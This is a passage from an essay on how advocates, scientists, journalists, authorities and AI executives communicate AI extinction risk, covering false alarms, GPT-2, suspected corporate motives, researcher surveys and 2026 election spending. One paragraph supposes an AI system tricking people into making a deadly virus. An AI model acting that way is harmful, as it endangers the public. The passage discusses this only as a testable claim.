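The Seismic researchers have at least published their plan, so a journalist or a rival can find out what they hope for. But few of the parents who see a campaign's advertisements will read the plan. One person who thinks the extinction risk "massively overblown" wrote in an online discussion of this strategy that he wouldn't join a movement focused only on extinction, but would join one about plainly visible harms. The strategy could win supporters like him. Before he volunteers, he should know that some of the organisers hope to use his support against a danger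 he doesn't believe in.

An advocate can tell him so without losing the argument if the law she wants serves both purposes. She can say that testing chatbots before release would protect children, and that she also wants it because it might catch something much worse. Ellen would find this harder to say about the data centre. If the town refuses the permit, the company may build in the next county and train the same models there. Her neighbours would keep their water, but the danger that brought her to the meeting would be almost unchanged.

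## What false alarms and suspected motives cost

Suppose Ellen tells the town meeting that she fears human extinction from AI, and ten years later it hasn't happened. Her neighbours may decide she was foolish, although someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% expects it not to happen. If they also learn that she owned shares in a rival data centre, they may decide she was never sincere.

### Why reasonable warnings often fail to come true

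Weather forecasters can decide when a warning is worth giving with a simple rule called the *cost-loss rule*. They should warn if the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that a precaution would prevent, is greater than the cost of the precaution. If a flood would do damage of 80 and sandbags would prevent 50 of it, they should multiply the probability of the flood by 50.

If sandbags cost one-fiftieth as much as the flood damage they would prevent, a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. It would not be a mistake for a forecaster to warn at exactly 2%, even though this would produce about 49 false alarms for every flood.

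Suppose an advocate warns of five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, an avoidable loss of 50 and a precaution that costs 1. Together the precautions cost 5 and save an expected 25, so all five warnings are worth giving. But there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the dangers occurs, in which case every warning will have been a false alarm even though the advocate judged every case correctly.

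If an advocate gives each of five disasters a 10% chance and none happens, the public has only weak evidence that he exaggerates. A listener might at first think it equally likely that his estimates are right and that the true chance is only 1% each time. The chance of seeing no disasters was 59% if he was right and 95% if his estimates were ten times too high, so she should now be 62% confident that he exaggerates. It would take 31 predictions in a row without a disaster to make her 95% confident. If he had said that each disaster *would* happen, the first one that didn't would have proved him wrong.

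The example assumes that precautions are cheap. If a precaution costs 20 instead of 1, the chance has to be above 40% for a warning to be worth giving. People also remember a false alarm for longer if they gave up a lot to heed it, as when a family evacuates for a hurricane that turns away.

### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm does further harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. In the flood example, suppose that each false alarm does damage worth 1 by weakening later responses. The forecaster should then warn only when the chance of a flood is above about 4%, instead of 2%. The advocate could still give all five warnings, but how much trust people lose is an empirical question.

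The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory. He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled the threat. When he warned them again, they tended to react with less fear. But people can be less afraid and still take precautions, and the experiment didn't test this because the volunteers had no way to protect themselves.

Tornado warnings in the United States offer a more realistic test, because most are false alarms. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter. Some have found more deaths and injuries in places with a higher rate of false alarms, which suggests that people there had stopped taking shelter. Others surveyed residents and found that they had little idea how often their local warnings had been false. Residents of places with many false alarms were also no less likely to say they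 took shelter. Casualties are a better measure than what people report, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties, such as how many people live in mobile homes.

Warnings about AI come from many people and may take a decade to test, whereas tornado warnings come often, from one official source, and people know within an hour whether they were right. The public may therefore judge everyone who warns about AI together. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, for example, Jones (2026) dismisses the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger partly because Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and because Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Coxon and Hubinger didn't make those predictions, and Gates and Musk were making promises, not warnings. But readers who have heard technologists repeatedly be wrong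 may not distinguish between the speakers, or between promises and warnings.

Jones thinks people are becoming more suspicious and no longer know what to believe, but polls don't show that they have stopped worrying. Companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause, which Musk signed, and no catastrophe followed. If false alarms had made the public indifferent, concern should have been low by September 2026. Yet in a poll of 1,277 American adults that month, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

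The polls make it unlikely that three years of unfulfilled warnings had worn out the public's concern, but they can't show whether particular speakers lost credibility, because people can fear AI while distrusting everyone who talks about it. Concern might also have been even higher without those warnings, and people had new reasons to worry, including the summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

### The model that OpenAI held back

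Critics of AI companies often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019, and it could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

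Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They also objected that outsiders couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have, and that other laboratories could soon build their own. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Today GPT-2 looks harmless, and anyone can download far more capable models. OpenAI's caution might explain the lack of misuse before November, but little harm followed the full release either, so the delay probably prevented very little. OpenAI had identified a real problem but wrongly attributed it to GPT-2. People later used better models for fraud and spam on a large scale.

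The decision may still have been reasonable under the cost-loss rule. The nine-month delay mostly inconvenienced researchers, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. The greater harm was to OpenAI's reputation. Many people remember that the company called a weak model too dangerous to release, but forget that it was worried about fake news and had said it might be wrong.

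### A century of failed prophecies

The argument from past false alarms includes cases much older than GPT-2. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists technological disasters that many people have expected to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation has survived so far, and the essay concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

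It dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. People had worried earlier that coal would run out, but few besides intellectuals shared that worry. After 1918, writers everywhere warned that ever more destructive weapons would end civilisation. In Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel, poison gas wipes out the population of Europe. Some of them correctly predicted the bombing of cities but overestimated what it would achieve.

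Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. But if the record shows that societies keep producing fears of this kind whatever the evidence, the popularity of a new one is weak evidence that it is true. Someone who became worried about AI only because everyone else seemed worried should take this seriously, but it is a much weaker reply to someone with a specific argument about why a superintelligence would be hard to control.

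The list is also short, with only four entries besides AI. If each had carried a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance that none of them did would have been 66%. The record therefore fits the view that these dangers were imaginary almost as well as the view that they were serious and we were fairly lucky. Two of the four, nuclear war and global warming, also aren't over.

Advocates often reply that warnings prevented some disasters. The ozone layer is the best example. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Someone who knew only that the disaster never came might call the warning a false alarm. The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong, even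 in countries that had made less effort.

The fears of the 1920s don't fit this reply well. According to Palladium, they led to the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warship construction. But a second world war came anyway, with worse weapons than the first, and civilisation survived it, so people had been wrong about what such a war would do.

A stranger reply applies to warnings of extinction, which always look like false alarms in hindsight because nobody is left to record a true one. Imagine 100 worlds that each run a 10% risk of extinction. Everybody dies in about ten of them, and people in the rest look back on a false alarm. If the risk had been 50%, only about fifty worlds would have survivors, but those survivors would see the same thing.

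The record still has some value, because survivors can count smaller disasters, and a technology that could kill everyone would probably more often kill many people but not everyone. Several of the old prophecies, such as mass starvation, also predicted disasters that many people would have survived. Philosophers dispute whether our own survival is evidence that past risks were low. But a critic can't treat the fact that humanity has never gone extinct as a long run of successful tests.

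### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

Many critics of the September warnings cared less about whether the warnings would come true than about who gained from them. They made three charges.

One suspected motive for the warnings is to advertise the product. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars each. Investors want to know what could justify that price, and a technology that might end the human race sounds powerful enough. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", writes Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Marx also thinks that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress potential investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that insiders who warn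 of extinction are also telling us that their own work matters more than anything else.

Another charge is that companies use the warnings to divert attention from present harms. The third is *regulatory capture*, which happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its largest firms. A public that believes AI is as dangerous as plutonium may want only a few big, well-connected companies to handle it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

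The blogger Scott Alexander answered all three in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander (2026) calls the idea that the warnings are a corporate plot "clearly false" because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His second argument has the most striking evidence. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei wasn't working in technology, he had a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that in a meeting OpenAI's president, Greg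 Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. At least in that meeting, people treated talk of catastrophe as an obstacle to business rather than a way to attract it.

Alexander also names people who were willing to give up money to speak, which makes it unlikely that they were trying to raise the value of their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

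### What AI researchers say

Alexander bases his claim about outside experts on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

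The survey is one of a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for the previous survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer to the same question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, because a minority gave very high estimates.

Only about 15% of the researchers Grace contacted for that survey took part, and those who were worried might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was 5% both for the whole group and for respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, so committed campaigners can't have produced the figure.

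The *FAQ* adds that researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%. This helps Alexander more than the total does, because his claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders requires a comparison between them. A survey made up mostly of academics shows only that many outsiders are concerned. Medians of at least 5% in both groups make it very hard to argue that the companies invented the fear, though they don't prove that the groups are equally worried.

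The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the survey because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that researchers' answers change substantially with the wording of a question. Grace herself treats the figures as rough estimates, and thinks they matter mainly because people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried.

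This makes the survey good evidence of what researchers believe but weak evidence of what will happen. Alexander mostly uses it to show what researchers believe. Advocates who quote it also need to keep to its wording. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive.

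Two small polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that researchers remain divided. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050, three mathematicians put it at 60 to 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

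### What the reply leaves open

Serazio says that AI companies' warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and that the risks can be real while the advertising works too. Alexander convincingly refutes a different claim, that the companies made up a danger they don't believe in. Amodei's opinions in 2013 have no bearing on how an investor hears him in 2026. To test Serazio's claim, someone would have to find out whether the warnings make investors and customers more interested in AI or put them off.

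A sincere belief can also serve the believer's interests. A person convinced that AI will transform the world is more likely than most to start an AI company and to fear what AI could do. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes the myth itself. If so, we would expect to see the early warnings that Alexander collects, and they would be honest but possibly wrong.

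His evidence does even less to settle the worry about capture. If Anthropic supported a law requiring anyone who trains a large model to hold a licence costing $50 million a year, its leaders might truly believe the law would save lives, but it would still shut out competitors who couldn't pay. Reading the bill to see which companies it would restrain most is a better way to check for this than asking how sincere its supporters are. A limit on training the very largest models, for example, would restrict the leading companies first.

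Anyone's motives can be questioned. Alexander points out that LeCun, who isn't worried about AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair reply to people who bring up only the worried side's financial interests, but it doesn't show that LeCun is wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't show that Hubinger is wrong.

People may act on such suspicions even when the facts contradict them. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* attributes the decline less to new evidence about vaccines than to falling trust in institutions, and notes that many sceptics think drug companies put profit first and have captured their regulators. An advocate with shares, a salary or a grant at stake should therefore disclose it before an opponent does.

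### Predictions that people can check

Hubinger gave both a probability and a period, so if everyone is alive in 2036, he can fairly say he thought that outcome more likely. Coxon gave a date but no probability, so in 2030 readers will decide for themselves how wrong he was. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, finds Coxon's account plausible overall but already thinks it exaggerates how soon the danger will come. If an advocate gets the date wrong, people who would have believed the rest of the warning may reject it too.

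Numerical estimates of the danger can also draw criticism. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses them as "bullshitting and spitballing", because nobody has a basis for them. Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on the BBC but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Advocates who give a number can include the same admission.

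One decade without a disaster can't show whether a 10% forecast of one was right, but a long list of dated predictions can show whether an advocate's estimates are generally accurate. If an advocate gives each of 50 independent events a 10% chance, and those estimates are right, about five should happen, and there is only a 0.5% chance that none will. The predictions would have to be about lesser events, such as when an AI system will first do a certain kind of research without help. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasts for a single year may therefore do little to show who is right about the longer term, unless the two sides pick events on which they disagree.

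A prompt correction limits the damage from a wrong or badly worded claim. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would later say that each of various AI futures had come about, but it published the results as if they were the chances of those futures. After a critic noticed, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the scenario of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, called the change "awesome" and thanked both the institute and the critic.

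Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they become like religious arguments, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Nobody can test extinction itself, but researchers can test many of the steps towards it. Some advocates think an AI system could trick people into making a deadly virus, or make one in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks this would probably fail, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. An advocate who relies on this route could say now that she will lower her estimate of the risk if, by 2030, AI systems still can't carry out harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty without expert help. Xing could also say what result would make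 him raise his estimate.

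## Who owes the public a balanced picture

If Eric Xing and an advocate who disagrees with him each presented only their own best arguments about AI and deadly viruses, people who heard both might still get a fair picture. So perhaps only the debate as a whole has to be balanced.

### The courtroom argument

People who hold this view often compare public debate to a trial. A defence lawyer looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case and doesn't tell the jury which parts she finds convincing. The prosecutor looks for weaknesses in her case, and the jury hears both. Two people trying to win may uncover more than a single person trying to be fair, who can settle on a theory early and stop looking for evidence against it.

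If advocates are like trial lawyers, Jacob Coxon had no duty to mention AI's benefits, because AI companies already spend heavily on describing them. But the comparison depends on four features of a trial: a judge enforces rules of evidence, both sides can afford to make their case, everyone knows which side each lawyer is on, and the jury listens to the whole case.

In court, a lawyer can object to a false claim and cross-examine the person who made it, but nobody has that power in the public debate about AI. Safe to Say, a service that tests messages for people campaigning for AI regulation, suggests telling the public that the AI industry "spent $175 million on super PACs", which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to its website, two rival groups spent this money on the 2026 primaries, the contests in which parties choose their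 candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found only $50.7 million in the official records. One of the two groups also wants stricter regulation.

The larger figure may come from adding two groups' plans together. In February, one group planned to spend up to $125 million and the other hoped to raise $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Together, these come to $175 million.

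Courts can also make each side hand over documents. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and critics mainly see what the companies choose to publish. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. However, the public may never see the answers.

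In the November 2026 elections, the two sides had similar amounts to spend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz back Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others back Public First, which wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, by Public First's own count. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which covers only federal candidates up to 20 October, gives about $34 million for the industry side and $39 million for the side that wants stronger safeguards.

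Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary 39% to 35% even though the safety side spent about $15 million supporting him and the industry side spent $8.3 million opposing him.

Lobbying is harder to divide between the sides, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta don't all want the same laws, and some of them favour more oversight. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the first three spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, though their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

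AI's backers also gave to politics more generally. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. That money may have bought influence over AI policy, but the donors presumably cared about other issues too.

A bigger problem is that the AI industry paid for much of both campaigns. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a non-profit linked to Public First, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for elections. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Voters therefore heard two parts of one industry disagree about regulation,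 while people who wanted the companies to stop altogether had no advocate with comparable funds.

Jurors can see which side a lawyer represents, but people who see a political advertisement may not know whose interests it serves. The AI super PAC Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. Leading the Future supported both a Utah Democrat and a Texas Republican. One advertisement praised the Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another called the Republican a "MAGA warrior".

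Neither side made itself easy to identify. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says that the committees had nondescript names, such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, and that some of the safety side's donors are anonymous. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Voters who saw the committees' advertisements might not have known they were connected to AI.

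**An attentive judge.** In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites earlier polls in which voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% could include people who were angry about their electricity bills rather than concerned about AI. Even voters who care about AI may not have heard both sides, because they can stop listening after one advertisement, while jurors have to sit through the whole trial.

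So the public debate about AI only partly meets the condition of comparable resources and barely meets the other three. The courtroom argument is a poor defence of the election advertisements, but a better one of a campaigner who openly argues for one side at a public debate where an opponent will answer her.

### Advocates, witnesses and honest brokers

Even in court, some people aren't allowed to be one-sided. Witnesses swear to tell the whole truth. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that might help clear the accused, partly because the state has more power and has usually gathered the evidence. Coxon's readers could reasonably have taken him for a witness to what people at Anthropic believed. If so, it isn't obvious that he had a lawyer's freedom to leave things out.

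Roger Pielke Jr., whose "good news" about natural disasters Adam Briggle criticised, drew a related distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An *issue advocate* tries to narrow people's choices to the one she prefers. An *honest broker* sets out the options and lets people choose according to their own values. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate recommends one restaurant, and the honest broker gives him a guide to all the restaurants in town.

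Pielke thinks a democracy needs both advocates and honest brokers. He objects mainly to stealth advocacy, in which an expert promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. On AI, an honest broker might compare a pause, licences for large models, legal liability and no new rules, and explain the downsides of each if the danger turned out to be large or small. One person would struggle to do this fairly, and Pielke thinks committees with varied members are better suited to it.

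The roles are hard to keep apart in practice. In Issues in Science and Technology, Briggle recalls learning in Pielke's class that facts alone don't settle such disputes, because each side assembles facts to suit its priorities. He was surprised when Pielke later urged people to be "factful" about the climate, as though one set of facts could settle the matter.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that a job can't by itself make it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. He discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, then beheaded him, then went on working for the revolutionaries. Sanson could say that he was only doing his job, and doing it well. Applbaum also rejects the defence that a professional's role changes what kind of act it is. A lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something she knows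 is false is still deceiving them, even if she calls it "advocacy".

This doesn't rule out every one-sided role. Poker players may bluff because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that includes bluffing, and people who go to a public debate know that each speaker will argue for one side. But the voters in Utah hadn't agreed to join a contest over AI regulation. So an advocate who says "I'm only the campaigner" still has to explain why her listeners would accept what she does if they understood it.

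### Why people forgive alarms

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, thinks the public judges people who raise alarms more leniently than people who reassure. He compares activists to smoke alarms. It is annoying when one goes off over burnt toast, but one that stays silent during a fire can get people killed. People therefore put up with some exaggeration from a campaigner and much less from a company that says its product is safe.

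This is the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule, and it too assumes that false alarms are cheap.

The cases in earlier sections give Sandman only partial support. People were still quoting Stephen Schneider's remark about "scary scenarios" against him years later, and Karen Hao lost at least one reader over her mistake about water. Many people still mock OpenAI for holding back GPT-2. Perhaps the public forgives only campaigners, because it expects them to exaggerate, and holds scientists, journalists and companies to a stricter standard. Or these three may have happened to draw unusually harsh critics.

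The NBC exit poll, which NDTV Profit also reports, found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it. This doesn't settle the question, because voters may have been judging the technology rather than the people who reassured them about it. A better test would show people a forecast that turned out wrong, randomly vary who made it and whether it was too alarming or too reassuring, then ask whether they would believe the forecaster next time.

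Even if Sandman is right, he has explained what campaigners can get away with, which is different from what they owe their listeners.

### The campaigner and the scientist

A campaigner for a pause in AI development can leave out benefits that wouldn't change the case for the pause. She doesn't have to present her opponents' arguments when her audience can easily find them. But she should say which group she speaks for, who pays for it and what she ultimately wants, especially if she is asking for licences in the hope of getting a ban later.

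Hiding what a campaign is about can also backfire on the campaigner. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to NDTV Profit, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. If the group had stated its aims in the advertisements, someone would probably have asked him about AI rules sooner.

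A research scientist has less freedom, because people rely on her to report what she knows. She can leave out technical detail, policy advice and dangers outside her field. She should give her best estimate, say how uncertain it is, and make clear which claims come from her own research and which are her opinion. She should also mention serious disagreement among her colleagues.

Scientists may think they should understate a danger when in doubt. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared climate scientists' predictions with later observations and found that the scientists had tended to underestimate important changes. They suggest this happened because scientists value restraint and distrust dramatic results, including their own. Scientists may also expect more criticism for a false alarm than for false reassurance.

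Forecasts of sea-level rise show how such caution can mislead. In 2007 the UN's climate panel published a range that left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because researchers couldn't yet model it well. The panel disclosed the omission, but someone who saw only the range could easily have missed it. Suppose that known causes will raise the sea by 40 cm and that faster ice flow will add between 0 and 40 cm. Leaving out the faster flow gives 40 cm, which sounds cautious but is the lowest possible total. If every total from 40 to 80 cm is equally likely, the best central estimate is 60 cm.

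The climate study covers one field and a limited number of predictions, so it can't show that AI researchers also err towards understatement. Coxon says senior people in AI do soften their fears in public. But some researchers have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their systems will become, since this can attract funding and attention. A scientist who leaves out a danger because she can't measure it should say so, and say which way the omission is likely to push her estimate.

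Briggle calls the opposite of fearmongering "fact mongering", by which he means treating one reassuring set of facts as the whole truth, or assuming that a statement isn't a fact if it can still frighten people. A researcher can report a frightening result plainly without campaigning about it.

### The journalist and the public authority

A columnist or documentary film-maker can argue for one side if the audience knows the work is one-sided. They can leave out many of the other side's arguments, but should make clear which claims or scenes describe the worst case and whether the experts work for companies with a stake in the answer. A news reporter should also say roughly how expert opinion is divided. Giving two opposing experts equal time doesn't show that, and can make opinion look evenly split when it isn't.

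David Wallace-Wells faced this choice when writing about climate change. In *The Uninhabitable Earth*, a 2017 article for *New York Magazine*, he argued that people weren't frightened enough. Some scientists denounced the article, while others wondered whether they had been too quiet. The magazine later published a version annotated with his sources, so readers could check which claims were well supported.

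Opinion writers can also mislead by reassuring. In a Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, the editors write that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". This is true, but a reader may easily take it to mean that experts agree extinction won't happen. They don't agree on that either, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5%. Including that figure would have prevented the misreading. The editors do add that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously, and they ask Congress for new rules.

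A public authority, such as a health ministry or a government body that tests AI models, speaks for everyone and can sometimes force people to obey. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should publish the evidence behind its advice, including any evidence against it. It should also describe the other options, as Pielke's honest broker does.

That doesn't mean it has to stay neutral. *2016 Guestbook* (Sandman, 2016) discusses what authorities told people about Zika, a virus that can harm unborn children. American and Canadian officials advised pregnant women not to travel to affected areas, while most European authorities told them to ask a doctor. In June 2016 the World Health Organization recommended that people living in affected areas be told to consider delaying pregnancy. By September it no longer mentioned delay and asked only that they get counselling and contraception.

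Sandman accepts that the softer advice respects people's right to decide for themselves and may avoid political trouble. But he thinks authorities should say which choices they consider sensible, since people can hear an opinion and reject it. He also points out that warnings range from a ban with penalties to a polite request, and that an authority should make clear which kind it is giving.

The same applies to AI. If government testers think a company shouldn't release a model, it would be evasive to publish only a table of results and leave the public to work that out. They should give their opinion separately from the results, so that someone with different values can accept the results and reject the opinion. If ministers changed the advice to avoid annoying a company or another country, the public should know that too.

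### The company executive

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic promised to take the first step whether or not anyone else did.

Weeks later, reporters saw a draft prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale. The company hoped to list at a value of $2 trillion and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. But readers of the essay needed to know what Anthropic would do if its rivals refused, and whether it would gain or lose from a slowdown, which could delay its products or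 protect its lead.

The draft also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 80 of its 261 main pages covered risks and 48 described the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which had listed in June, gave about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the warning was still there. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

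American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the important risks, and investors can sue if a prospectus leaves one out. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a website, argued that the company had been able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, but that this would change when its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. The filing still included the warning, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using it only for publicity.

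But it is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued if it comes true, and it loses little by including one that never does. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list remote dangers, particularly after Evan Hubinger's public warning. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share listings, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic also warns investors that it depends on a few customers for much of its revenue, but it gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which danger it considers more likely.

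The law requires one section of the prospectus to be one-sided. Other sections are promotional, and in them Anthropic says AI could change the economy more than electricity did. Both kinds of section omit some useful facts. The Hindustan Times reports that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety, although Anthropic had said about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. An executive who says safety comes first should give that figure in the same speech.

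An executive who warns of a danger can leave out trade secrets, technical details that would help criminals, and most of the sales pitch. But he should disclose his financial stake, his company's own estimates of the danger, its serious incidents, and what it will do if competitors don't cooperate. He should tell investors, customers and legislators the same thing. Like a prosecutor, he controls evidence that the other side can't easily get, so he has a stronger duty than a campaigner to reveal what counts against him. Anthropic has also accepted a broader responsibility than most companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

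### When people hear only one speaker

All these roles assume that someone else will supply what a speaker leaves out, but most people don't hear the whole debate. They see one post, one advertisement or ten minutes of a film. If half the public hears only Coxon and the other half hears only Andrew Ng, the debate may be balanced even though nobody has had a balanced picture. Richard Yetter Chappell's demand that speakers consider what a general audience will conclude is hardest to reject when people hear only one side.

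A defender of the courtroom argument could reply that no one can fit a whole debate into one post. But courts face a similar problem when a lawyer asks a judge for an urgent order and the other side isn't there. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, she can still ask for what her client wants, but she must tell the judge all the important facts she knows, including those that hurt her case, because no opponent is there to raise them.

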